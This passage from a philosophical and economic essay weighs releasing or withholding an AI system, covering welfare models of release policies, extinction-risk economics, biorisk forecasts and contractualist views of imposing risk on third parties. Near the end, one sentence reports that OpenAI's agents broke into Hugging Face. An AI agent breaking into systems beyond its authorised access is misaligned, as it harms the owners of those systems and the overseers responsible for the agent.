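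If the developer gives each moral theory a probability and calculates an expected value, as it could with outcomes, the answer depends on the unit, just as it did when the developer tried to avoid the worse mistake. Suppose it knows that R would cause 200 losses, and is equally confident in two theories, one with an exchange rate of 100,000 hours per loss and the other with a rate of 500,000. Measured in hours, the average value of R is −10 million, which favours withholding. Measured in serious losses, it is +100, which favours release. The first calculation assumes that an hour has the same value on both theories, and the second assumes this of a serious loss. Nothing in either theory determines which assumption is right.

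Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison. Sceptics argue that it prevents us from hedging against moral error at all, because reasons from rival theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism seem incomparable. Tarsney's modest response, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, is that some theories share principles strong enough to provide a basis for comparing them. If the developer's two theories agreed about how bad a serious loss is and disagreed only about the value of free time, it would make sense to use losses as the common unit, and R would rank higher. W would rank higher if the theories instead agreed about time and disagreed about losses.

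The comparison is harder when one theory ranks the options without measuring the difference between them. A theory that forbids imposing serious losses on strangers for convenience ranks W above R, but may not specify by how much. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, examines three ways to combine theories with different structures: adding structure to the simpler theories, removing it from the richer ones, and combining the theories in several stages. He finds notable drawbacks in all three. So even a developer that knew every consequence, and took seriously only theories that clearly rank R and W, might be unable to rank them. This doesn't show that R and W are unranked, because the correct theory may rank them.

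### What votes and forced choices cannot show

How a board's members vote does not show which kind of gap the board faces. Suppose a board of nine votes five to four in favour of R. Each member might have a firm view, or might think the two options equally good and vote for either. Some might be guessing how many people the release would harm. Others might know the facts, find R and W unranked, and vote for R because the ballot required an answer.

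The same problem affects the data that developers use to train AI systems. A common method is to show people two answers from a language model, ask which is better, and train the system on their choices. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that this method does not let people report that two answers are incomparable to them. Someone who finds the answers incomparable may choose at random, and choose differently when she sees the same pair again. They prove that she will then appear irrational to a system that learns from her choices, although the fault lies in the method. A board member who votes for R in March and W in April, with no new evidence, may look unreliable for the same reason.

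Consistent choices are not much more informative, because someone who finds two options unranked may always pick the more cautious one out of habit. Wang points out that economists who infer preferences from choices usually assume that every pair of options is ranked. Their method will then produce a preference or indifference whatever the person thinks. Listing the options that no other option beats in every respect, which engineers call the Pareto front, doesn't help either. R saves more time and W harms fewer people, so both would be on the list whether they were equally good, they were unranked, or one was clearly better overall.

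The board could learn more by adding an option to abstain from ranking, but abstentions would be as ambiguous as the answer "neither better nor worse" in the career survey by Messerli and Reuter. To clarify them, the chair could first ask the members who abstained to compare R+ with W. Those who thought R and W equally good should now choose R+, while those who lacked evidence or found the options unranked may still abstain. The chair could then ask everyone to suppose that the release would cause exactly 50 losses, then 200, then 600. A member who can rank the options at all three figures was missing only evidence. One who still abstains at 200 may think that there is no correct exchange rate, or that there is one but she doesn't know it. The board will have to ask her which she believes.

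## Weighing benefit and risk on one scale

If every kind of benefit and harm can be converted into the same unit, any two options can be ranked. A developer can add up the effects of each option and choose the one with the highest total. Commey has built such a calculation for release policies, and the economist Charles Jones built one in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) that weighs AI-driven economic growth against the risk of human extinction.

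### The case for a single sum

A developer choosing between releasing (R) and withholding (W) can't avoid trading hours against losses. If it releases, it accepts one serious loss for every 250,000 hours saved, and if it withholds, it rejects that trade. Supporters of a single sum say the developer should state its rate openly so that others can criticise it.

A fixed rate also keeps a board from giving up benefits without reducing harm. Suppose a board judges two systems separately, in different months. It withholds the first, which would save users 30 million hours and cause 100 serious losses, and releases the second, which would save 20 million hours and cause the same number of losses. Reversing both decisions would have saved another 10 million hours with no additional losses. A board that applied the same rate to both systems could not release the second and withhold the first.

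Economists already put deaths and money on one scale by calculating the value of a statistical life from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones uses about this figure for a 40-year-old American. If each serious loss in R is a death and an hour of users' time is worth $40, one death equals 250,000 hours, and R and W tie. R is better if an hour is worth $50, and W is better if it is worth $30.

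These arguments support using one rate consistently, but they don't show that any particular rate is correct. A board that always used 150,000 hours per loss and a board that always used 400,000 would both avoid the waste but disagree about R. The $10 million figure comes from people's choices about risks to themselves, which leaves open whether a company may use it for strangers who never agreed to the risk.

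### Commey's welfare model

Commey considers a laboratory that has finished a model useful for both attack and defence, and asks which release policy would be best for society as a whole. There are four policies:

- controlled access, through hosting or some other gate;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and a public release follows;
- open weights with default safeguards;
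- open weights with minimal restrictions.

Withholding the model from everyone is not one of the four, so the model doesn't compare R with W directly.

The calculation starts with who has the capability and when. Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70, in Commey's illustrative figures. After an open release, both groups have the model immediately.

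The next step is to calculate the capability gap between attackers and defenders. The gap starts at 0.05 in the model's arbitrary units and rises by 1.10 once attackers have the capability. It falls once defenders have the capability, and falls further as more of them take part, because people who maintain different software in different places catch different problems. Defenders reduce the gap by 1.05 under controlled access and by 1.31 with safeguarded open weights, even after a 13% deduction for legitimate work that the safeguards obstruct.

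The model then uses a curve to convert the gap into harm, with large gaps causing disproportionately more harm than small ones. It adds the harm from misuse by opportunistic attackers, who depend on easy access. That harm is 0.62 a year with minimal restrictions, 0.24 with safeguards, and 0.02 under controlled access. The model sets these harms against a yearly benefit that covers privacy, competition and local control as well as ordinary usefulness. The benefit ranges from 0.08 under controlled access to 0.40 with minimal restrictions.

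The welfare of a policy is the total of its benefits minus its harms over time, less a one-time cost for losses that nobody can reverse:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the yearly benefit, H the yearly harm, and I the irreversible loss. The discount rate ρ, which is 0.35, makes later effects count for less.

Safeguarded open weights are the easiest policy to work through, because nobody waits for access and the yearly amounts never change. The integral is therefore the yearly amount divided by 0.35. The benefit of 0.34 a year comes to 0.971 in total. The yearly harm is 0.361 from the capability gap and 0.236 from opportunistic misuse, which comes to 1.703 in total. Subtracting this harm and an irreversible loss of 0.38 from the benefit leaves −1.112.

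The table shows the scores for all four policies and how often each came first when Commey varied thirteen of the inputs together. Commey used 2,048 settings spread evenly through a reference range and then a wider one.

| Policy | Baseline score | Settings won, reference range | Settings won, wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
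| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

All the scores are negative because harm exceeds benefit under every policy at the baseline, so only the differences between the scores matter. The highest-scoring window lasts 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation, since the calculation allowed no window longer than two years.

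### When broad release overtakes control

Commey also derives a threshold from a simpler version of the model, in which harm rises in a straight line with the capability gap. Suppose first that sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute. Controlled access would then keep the capability from them permanently, and broad release would be worse than control by some amount D. If attackers can find substitutes, control prevents less harm, and the disadvantage of release shrinks. Let K be the total discounted harm that these attackers would add if they had the capability from the start. Broad release overtakes control when their yearly rate of finding substitutes exceeds

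λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ), where θ = D/K.

For example, if D is 60% of K and the discount rate is 0.35, the threshold is 0.525 a year. Release is then better than control if attackers would need less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute.

Some cases have no threshold, because the better choice doesn't depend on how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. Control is better if opportunistic misuse or irreversible loss is so severe that D is at least as large as K. Release is better if its benefits are so large that D is zero or negative.

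### Facts, values and the choice of ranges

Commey describes all the inputs as illustrative assumptions, including the rates for finding substitutes. For example, nobody has measured how many attackers only a public release would enable, or how often a provider's controls block legitimate defensive work.

The shares in the table therefore show how much of a chosen range favours each policy. They are not probabilities, and they change with the range. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of settings in the narrowest of three ranges and 32.3% in the widest. The shares also vary within a range. In the reference range, controlled access wins in 2.5% of settings in the lowest quarter of values for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest quarter.

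Better evidence would narrow some of these ranges, but it could not determine every input. Most of the inputs involve both facts and values, though Commey does not sort them into these categories.

| Input | What evidence could supply | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a substitute | How long each group takes | Little, once "adequate substitute" has a definition |
| Opportunistic misuse | How many attacks occur and what they do | How bad each kind of attack is |
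| Yearly benefit | Who uses the model and for what | How much privacy or local control matters beside saved time |
| Irreversible loss | The chance of a catastrophe and its likely death toll | How bad a catastrophe is beside ordinary harm |
| Discount rate | When benefits and harms will arrive | How much less a later harm should count |

At the model's discount rate, a harm ten years from now counts only 3% as much as the same harm today. Many people would reject that figure for deaths, and the rate stays fixed in all three ranges.

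A value judgement about the irreversible loss can decide the result. The baseline figure of 0.38 for safeguarded weights could stand for a 1% chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 38 units. Varying this figure in Commey's equations, with everything else at the baseline, changes the best option twice. Immediate release with safeguards is best below about 0.27, the defender-first window is best from there to about 1.17, and controlled access is best above that. So two people could agree on every fact, including the chance of a catastrophe, and still disagree about whether the weights should ever become public, because one of them thinks a catastrophe would be a little over three times as bad as the other does.

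### Was the ranking found or assumed?

The equation gives each policy a single number, so any two policies will be either ranked or tied, even if the inputs are picked at random. The model can be used to work out which policy is best under given assumptions, but it assumes from the start that all the policies can be ranked on one scale. Commey says openly that the model takes the social value of catastrophic outcomes as an input, which is the most important of these assumptions.

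Someone who believes that some options can't be ranked can still use the equation, just as the earlier model used a range of exchange rates. She would fix the facts as well as the evidence allows, vary only the value judgements within permissible limits, and see whether the highest-scoring option changes. If the permissible figures for irreversible loss ran from 0.3 to 1.0, the defender-first window would score highest throughout, and she could recommend it without knowing the exact figure. If they ran from 0.3 to 1.5, neither the window nor controlled access would be better than the other.

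The 2,048 settings can't serve this purpose, because they vary facts and values together. When the winning option changes between two settings, the cause may be a different attack rate, which research could check, or a different view of how bad attacks are.

Whoever chooses the inputs may also have an interest in the result. Commey notes that a laboratory that sells subscriptions may prefer more restriction than is good for society, while one that wants its model to become an industry standard may prefer less. Either could get the answer it wants from the same equation by adjusting figures that nobody can check.

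### Growth against extinction

Jones measures how bad a catastrophe would be by how much people value being alive compared with having more to spend. In his simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He calls the risk figures "completely made up".

On his figures, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. One more year of AI gains each person 10% of a year's consumption but carries a 1% risk of losing a life worth *v* times that consumption. Continuing is therefore worthwhile while 0.01 × *v* is less than 0.10, which means until *v* reaches 10. *v* starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them while being alive matters as much as ever.

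How fast *v* rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which is the rate at which extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and *v* reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries about a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit, and *v* reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. That takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, it is best never to start, whichever value γ takes, because 0.02 × 6 exceeds 0.10.

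In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the technology. The table shows the highest risk at which the calculation still supports adoption, for three different rewards.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

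On this calculation, an AI system that would bring 10% growth and has a 10% chance of causing extinction is worth using if γ is 1.01 but not if γ is 2. With γ at 2, even infinite consumption would not justify the risk, but halving the death rate would. A lower death rate and extinction both affect how long people live, so the upper limit on what consumption can add does not reduce the value of living longer.

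Economists estimate γ from how people save and take financial risks. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cautions that such models use the same parameter to describe how a person spreads consumption over a lifetime and to determine how much existential risk humanity should accept. There is no obvious reason why one value should fit both.

Jones relies partly on a moral judgement here. When γ is 1 or less, his calculation justifies any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing, which he says is consistent with economists' usual focus on higher values. His reaction is sensible, but it means he uses a judgement about extinction to choose γ, when γ was supposed to determine that judgement. The calculation also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. As he acknowledges, many people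 think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than his tables allow.

### Estimating what users gain

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated how much Americans benefit from AI chatbots. They offered each user in their survey between $1 and $500 to give up all such tools for a month. From the share who accepted at each price in March 2026, they calculated an average value of $124.50 a month. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, this comes to $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a higher total of $183 billion for July 2026, based on a later survey, although the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

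The total depends heavily on a minority of users. Half would give up the tools for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. If every user valued them at the median, the March total would be about $16 billion. A welfare sum should use the average, because it counts everyone's benefit, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a limit higher than $500 would have raised the average. The users' answers were also hypothetical, since nobody had to stop using the tools.

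The survey valued all AI tools together, which is a bigger problem for a release decision because a developer needs to know what one more system would add for people who already have several. That could be far less than a proportional share of the $183 billion, because a user who loses one chatbot can switch to another. It could be more if the new system did something no other could.

### Estimating harm to third parties

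Some harm from AI is recorded. The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its 2025 figures, which list 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau said the true figures could be higher. The complaints show that the harm exists and give a rough idea of the reported losses, but a developer can't use them to calculate how much harm its own release would add. For a welfare sum, it would also need to know how many of these people would have been defrauded without AI, and which systems the criminals used.

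The largest possible harms have no such records. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers a scenario in which AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and a study of the other steps in an attack also gives worrying results. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. It puts the damage at about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion, which is $12 million per death.

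The $183 billion is an estimated benefit of tools that people already use, whereas this $120 billion in damage would occur only if future systems had a particular effect. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't show that AI is worth $63 billion a year. The subtraction also leaves out fraud and every other harm and benefit.

Forecasts of the same kind of risk vary widely. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median answer was also 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%.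 If an outbreak killed 100,000 people and each death counted as $10 million, the expected cost would be $50 million a year at the bottom of that range and $10 billion at the top. Both amounts cover all human-caused outbreaks, with or without AI.

Experiments can narrow the disagreement a little. Parry and colleagues asked the same people again after a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to reconstruct a virus. About 5% of those with access to language models completed the three main tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. But the trial used models from the summer of 2025, and the forecasters said their median would rise to 0.7% if the group with AI had a fivefold advantage in a later trial.

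These figures could still settle a decision if the lowest plausible benefit exceeded the highest plausible harm, or if the lowest plausible harm exceeded the highest plausible benefit. A small update to a widely used chatbot might meet one of these conditions. For a system that might help someone start an epidemic, reasonable forecasts could favor either release or withholding, even among people who share the same values.

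### Limits instead of a sum

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers set limits on risk and check them before deciding whether to proceed. It quotes guidance from the US standards agency NIST that development and deployment should stop where catastrophic risks are present, until the developer can manage them sufficiently. A risk limit rules out any release that exceeds it, however many people the release would help. If benefits and harms were instead added into a single total, a large enough benefit could outweigh any finite harm.

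With a limit on risk, the developer doesn't have to estimate benefits it can't measure, but setting the limit still requires a value judgement. Someone has to decide whether the acceptable yearly chance of causing an epidemic is one in a thousand or one in a million, and will probably consider what society would give up at each level. The limit also only separates releases that are too dangerous from the rest, so if both hosted access and open weights pass, the developer still has to compare them in some other way.

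## Benefit to users and risk to people who did not agree to it

A single total of benefits and risks does not show who gains and who loses. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden. Its economic benefits to the country outweigh the total risk to health, but the people who live near it bear all of the risk and receive only a small share of the benefits. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, therefore starts by identifying who faces the risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it. The same person may have more than one of these roles.

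In R, the developer decides and benefits, users benefit, and third parties only face the risk. Suppose 50 million users save an hour each, and the 200 serious losses fall among 200 million people who don't use the system. The developer knows there will be 200 victims but not who they will be. The philosophers who have studied such cases were not writing about AI release, so the applications to R and W are not theirs.

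### Many small benefits against a few grave losses

John Taurek argued in 1977 that the losses of different people do not add up to a bigger loss, because nobody suffers the total. If he could give a drug either to one dying stranger or to five others, he would toss a coin. On this view, 50 million saved hours do not add up to one huge benefit, since no user gains more than an hour. But the argument applies equally to harms, so a developer who accepted it would have no reason to prefer a release that harmed 20 people to one that harmed 200 other people.

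T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also doesn't add up different people's complaints. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) explains two limits on such objections. People may object only on their own behalf, so they can't pool their complaints. They also can't reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Killing one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort is therefore wrong, because his objection is far stronger than any one of theirs. If we compare one victim's serious loss with one user's hour in the same way, R is wrong, and would still be wrong with 500 million users.

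Many people want the number of people affected to matter in some choices but not in others. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann 2022) gives an example of each. It seems right to save one person from an early death rather than any number of people from mild headaches. But if we must choose between saving one person's legs and saving one arm for each of many people, the number who would lose an arm seems to matter. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) proposes a principle to explain both reactions. According to *On Limited Aggregation*, the principle says that a person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim against it. We then add up the strength of the relevant claims for each option and choose the option with the greatest total.

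On Voorhoeve's principle, whether R's total of 50 million hours can justify release depends on how the hours are divided among users. One hour is surely not relevant to a serious loss, so if every user saves one hour, the developer should withhold. But suppose 50,000 users save 1,000 hours each, about half a year of full-time work. That might be relevant to someone else's long illness, though perhaps not to her death. If it is relevant, the hours count again, and the developer again has to look for an exchange rate between hours saved and harm done.

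Limited aggregation might also favour withholding two systems when a developer's board considers them one at a time, but releasing both when it considers them together. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* accepts that when we combine two choices, the groups that lost each one separately may win, and argues that this is unavoidable but not devastating. A board that used the principle would still need a reason for considering its decisions separately or together.

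### Prospects beforehand or losses afterwards

Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand (ex ante) or by the losses that can be expected to result (ex post). Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example that Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

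- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 leaves 999,000 children in full health but is certain to fail for 1,000 children whose names we know.

Frick prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. If full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0, Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, against 8 for Vaccine 1, so we can tell every child that we did what was best for her. On the ex post view, Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 2, because some child will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2, and her complaint is stronger than anyone's about a paralysed leg.

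Every child in Frick's example has something to gain from the gamble. In R, the people who gain and the people at risk are different, as in Endörfer's example of air travel, where debris from planes occasionally injures people on the ground who never fly. An ex ante contractualist would compare each user's complaint with each third party's. Each third party faces a one-in-a-million chance of a serious loss. At the rates assumed permissible earlier, from 100,000 to 500,000 hours per loss, that risk is equivalent to losing between 6 and 30 minutes. Each user loses an hour if the system is withheld. The user's complaint is stronger at all these rates, so release is permissible on this view, even though the same rates leave R and W unranked in total value.

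This result depends on how many people share the risk. If all 200 losses fell on a group of 10,000 journalists whom attackers wanted to silence, each would face a 2% chance of loss, equivalent to at least 2,000 hours, and release would be wrong. Hansson's example of a gas leak gives some support to treating concentrated risk differently. A factory can send in a repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or let the gas out, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Letting it out leads to ten expected deaths instead of 0.9, but Hansson thinks a rational person might still refuse to send the repairman because it would be unfair to him.

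On the ex post view, somebody will suffer a serious loss if the developer chooses R, and her complaint is stronger than any user's. By the same reasoning, air travel should be banned, which most people find hard to accept.

Rüger challenges the ex ante view with a version of Vaccine 3 in which a computer failure has destroyed the list of the 1,000 children for whom the vaccine will fail. Every child now has the same prospects as under Vaccine 2, so Frick must allow it, but Rüger objects that losing a list shouldn't make a wrong act permissible. In another of his examples, a villain will either kill the one hostage behind ordinary glass or disfigure the 25 behind stronger glass. If we know who is behind the ordinary glass, contractualists agree that we should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 out of 10 if the villain kills and 9.52 if he disfigures,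 so on Frick's view we should let him kill the one hostage.

R resembles the vaccine case in which the list is missing. On Frick's view, release would become wrong if someone leaked the names of the 200 people attackers would harm, even though the same people would suffer the same losses. A developer could therefore have a motive to avoid finding out who is most at risk. But Frick's defence of acting in ignorance applies only when finding out would cost too much, so a developer that avoided a cheap study could not rely on that defence.

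Now suppose that R also saves each third party an hour a year, because public offices that use the system answer letters sooner. Each would gain 60 minutes in return for a risk equivalent to at most 30 minutes, so release would improve everyone's prospects. It would also save another 200 million hours, which makes it better than withholding in total value at every permissible rate. An ex post contractualist would still object on behalf of the 200 victims, because an hour saved hardly compensates them for the harm.

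### Consent and compensation

Someone who chooses to use a system may accept some of its risks, but third parties have made no such choice. Asking them all for permission is not practical. Hansson points out that if actual consent were required, you could stop anyone from driving in your town, and others could stop you from heating your house with coal. Since any one person could refuse, R could never get the agreement of 200 million people.

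Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know their own position. Hansson doubts that people would agree, because they deal with risk in different ways. Even if they all wanted the best expected outcome, they could not rank R and W without the right exchange rate. Someone who could be any of the 250 million people in the example would expect to save 12 minutes by choosing R, but she would also face a risk equivalent to losing about 5 minutes at the lowest permissible rate and 24 at the highest.

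Compensation may be more practical. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for each loss, leaving the victim no worse off than if the developer had withheld the system. Paying all 200 victims would cost $100 million, or $2 per user. An ex post contractualist could then accept R, since nobody would have a strong complaint.

For the same $100 million, the developer could instead pay all 200 million third parties 50 cents each in advance and give the victims nothing more. Endörfer argues that an ex ante contractualist has no reason to object, because both schemes are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. He thinks it would be callous to tell someone who had lost an arm that she had already received her 50 cents. A defender of the ex ante view might reply that we also have a duty to help people in need. Endörfer answers that if this duty required help equal to full compensation, the ex post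 view would also permit the activity, so it would no longer be too restrictive. If the duty required only emergency help, the victim would remain much worse off than she needed to be.

Compensation fails if the victim dies, because they cannot receive it. It is also difficult when nobody can identify the victims. In one of Hansson's examples, a chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 people become ill, and about five of them would otherwise have stayed well, but nobody can tell which five.

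Harm from an AI system may be just as hard to trace. Suppose 10,000 people already lose a similar amount to fraud each year, and R adds 200. Fully compensating all 10,200 would cost $5.1 billion, or $102 per user, which is more than most people would pay to save an hour. Sharing $100 million among them would give each about $9,800, so the 200 would get far less than they lost.

### A fair exchange of risks

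Hansson proposes that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. He considers a series of rules for when the right is overridden. The table applies them to R as first described, where third parties gain nothing.

| Nobody may be put at risk unless… | Result for R |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit to anyone outweighs the risk | Unclear, if R and W are unranked |
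| a greater benefit to that person outweighs it | Wrong |
| that condition holds, or many people share the same risk in a system that benefits her | Wrong, unless she benefits from a system of such risks |
| the risk belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | Depends on what else the system gives her |
| the system is also equitable | Depends also on whether she gets a fair share |

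Hansson rejects the first rule because it lets us put one person at risk solely to benefit another. The second would stop almost all traffic, since other people's driving rarely benefits you. The third allows driving, because you may impose the same risk on others that they impose on you. The fourth also allows people to exchange different kinds of risk. For example, you might breathe pollution from a factory whose products you never buy, while using products from another factory that pollutes someone else's air. Hansson adds fairness in the final rule because otherwise a society could give nearly all the dangerous work to one class, as long as that class was slightly better off than it would be outside society.

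Under the final rule, a third party might have to accept the risk from R if she uses other AI systems that put R's users at similar risk and save her ten hours a year. Someone who avoids AI would need some other benefit, such as better medical care.

The rule is hard to apply because the result depends on what counts as the system. Modern industry as a whole benefits almost everyone, so a developer could use it to justify nearly any release. If R alone counts as the system, it fails the rule. A developer that relies on Hansson's rule should at least be able to show that the wider arrangement needs releases like R, and that people who bear its risks without using it receive a fair share of its benefits.

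### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Philippa Foot imagined a rescuer driving to save five people. Most of us think he may drive past someone who needs help, but may not run over a person trapped on the road to reach the five. In both cases one person dies and five live, so the difference seems to be between causing a death and failing to prevent one. In the original example, R leads to serious losses, while under W users only miss a chance to save an hour. If causing harm is worse than failing to benefit someone, this counts in favour of W.

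The choice is different if withholding leaves people without protection. Suppose hospitals would use the system to prevent 300 serious losses from attacks that already happen every year. R would then lead to 200 losses and W to 300. R is better in total value at every exchange rate, because it leads to fewer losses and saves more time. But someone might still say that the developer should not cause 200 losses to prevent 300.

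This objection is weaker if the same 200 million people face both dangers, because release then lowers each person's risk from 1.5 to 1 in a million. It is stronger if the system protects patients of large hospitals and endangers patients of small clinics that can't afford it. The developer should also check whether it could protect people without a full release, for instance by giving the system only to hospitals. The developer has a stronger duty to help if the attackers are using a model it released earlier, because it contributed to the danger.

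Often the harm happens because other people misuse the developer's system. Those people are mainly responsible, but this does not excuse the developer entirely, since responsibility is not a fixed amount that people divide between them. A chemist who sells poison to a customer who has announced a murder shares the blame, but a shop that sells kitchen knives usually doesn't, even though a few buyers will hurt someone.

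R lies somewhere between the two. The developer knows that 200 people will suffer serious losses, but not which users will harm them. Its blame depends largely on which losses it could have prevented. If checking users' identities would stop 150 of the losses at little cost, a developer that skips the checks is much more to blame for those 150 than for the other 50. A developer that hosts its system can also act when it sees signs of misuse, and it becomes more responsible if it ignores them. If it releases the weights, it has to take most precautions beforehand. A developer has no outside attacker to blame when its own systems do the harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

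A developer might argue that attackers would have obtained another model anyway. This affects the comparison of value. If 150 of the 200 victims would have suffered the same losses under W, R adds only 50 victims and is better than W at every permissible rate. But the argument is a weaker defence against the charge of helping attackers, just as a getaway driver is not excused by the fact that the robbers could have found someone else.

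### Unranked, impermissible or in a cycle

If third parties have a right against risk and nothing overrides it, R is impermissible and W is the only option left. The developer can then choose without knowing whether R is better than W, worse, equally good, on a par or incomparable. Saving 500 million hours instead of 50 million would make R better than W at every permissible rate, but R would still be impermissible, because saving users more time does not remove other people's right.

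The right not to be exposed to risk can't be absolute, however. Robert Nozick asked whether it violates someone's rights to impose even a slight chance of a harm that would itself violate them. If it always did, nobody could drive a car, and no developer could release anything. Hansson considers cancelling the right below some level of probability but, like Nozick, finds this unconvincing. People who think that stealing a pin violates someone's rights don't accept a minimum amount of harm, so they have no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability. Under Hansson's own rule, the developer has to ask whether a system of risks benefits each person exposed to it. This still requires a comparison, but of one person's risks with her own benefits, which is often easier than comparing one person's losses with another's gains.

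A board may also feel that it will wrong someone whatever it does. In the version where hospitals need protection, it might think it owes something to both the 200 people harmed by release and the 300 harmed by withholding. This feeling doesn't show that the options are unranked. As *Incommensurable Values* explains, someone forced to choose which of her two children will live may face two equally bad options and two equally strong obligations. People may also regret losing something irreplaceable even when they chose the better option.

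Limited aggregation can also make each option worse than one of the others. In Mann's example, the options are to save one person from death, 100 people from serious injury, or a million people from headaches. She assumes that headaches are relevant to serious injuries, and serious injuries to death, but headaches are not relevant to death. Preventing the injuries is then better than saving the life, and preventing the headaches is better than preventing the injuries. But saving the life is better than preventing the headaches, because the headaches don't count when weighed against a death.

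A developer could face such a cycle if it had enough computing power for only one of three projects. One would prevent 200 deaths, another would spare 20,000 people a disabling illness, and the third would save 50 million people several weeks of tedious work each. R and W alone can't form a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three options.

| Result | What it means | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
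| R and W are unranked | Neither is better, and they are not equally good | A large enough change in the benefits or harms |
| R is impermissible | R is wrong, even if it is better | Consent, or some other condition that overrides the right |
| Three options form a cycle | Each option loses to another | Removing one of the options |

Voorhoeve deals with cycles by asking which claims are relevant given all the options. In Mann's example, the headaches then don't count because a life is at stake, and the best choice is to prevent the injuries. Mann argues that this method gives the wrong answer in other cases. On her view, a claim can be a reason to choose one option over another without being a reason to choose it overall.

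### What research ethics committees do

Medical researchers put some people at risk to gain knowledge that may help others, and ethics committees decide whether this is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Clinical Research* notes that philosophers have given surprisingly little attention to when people may impose such risks. *The Incommensurability of Research Risks and Benefits* (Martin, Meslin and colleagues, 1995) addresses the committees' problem. Physical harm to participants and knowledge for future patients have no obvious common unit, but they might still be ranked, as hours and losses might.

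Miller and Joffe write in *Limits to research risks* that it remains unclear how to weigh participants' risks against the benefits of medical knowledge to society. According to Foster's *Why Do Research Ethics Committees Disagree with Each Other?* (1995), committees want a study to answer a sensible question, avoid unnecessary harm and respect participants' autonomy. When a study can't meet all of these requirements, Foster says, they balance the competing moral claims.

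Committees can still make decisions without an exchange rate. The main US federal regulations require them to check that researchers minimise risks, select participants fairly and obtain informed consent. They must also check that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge. This last requirement still calls for a comparison, but the others can lead a committee to reject or redesign a study before making it.

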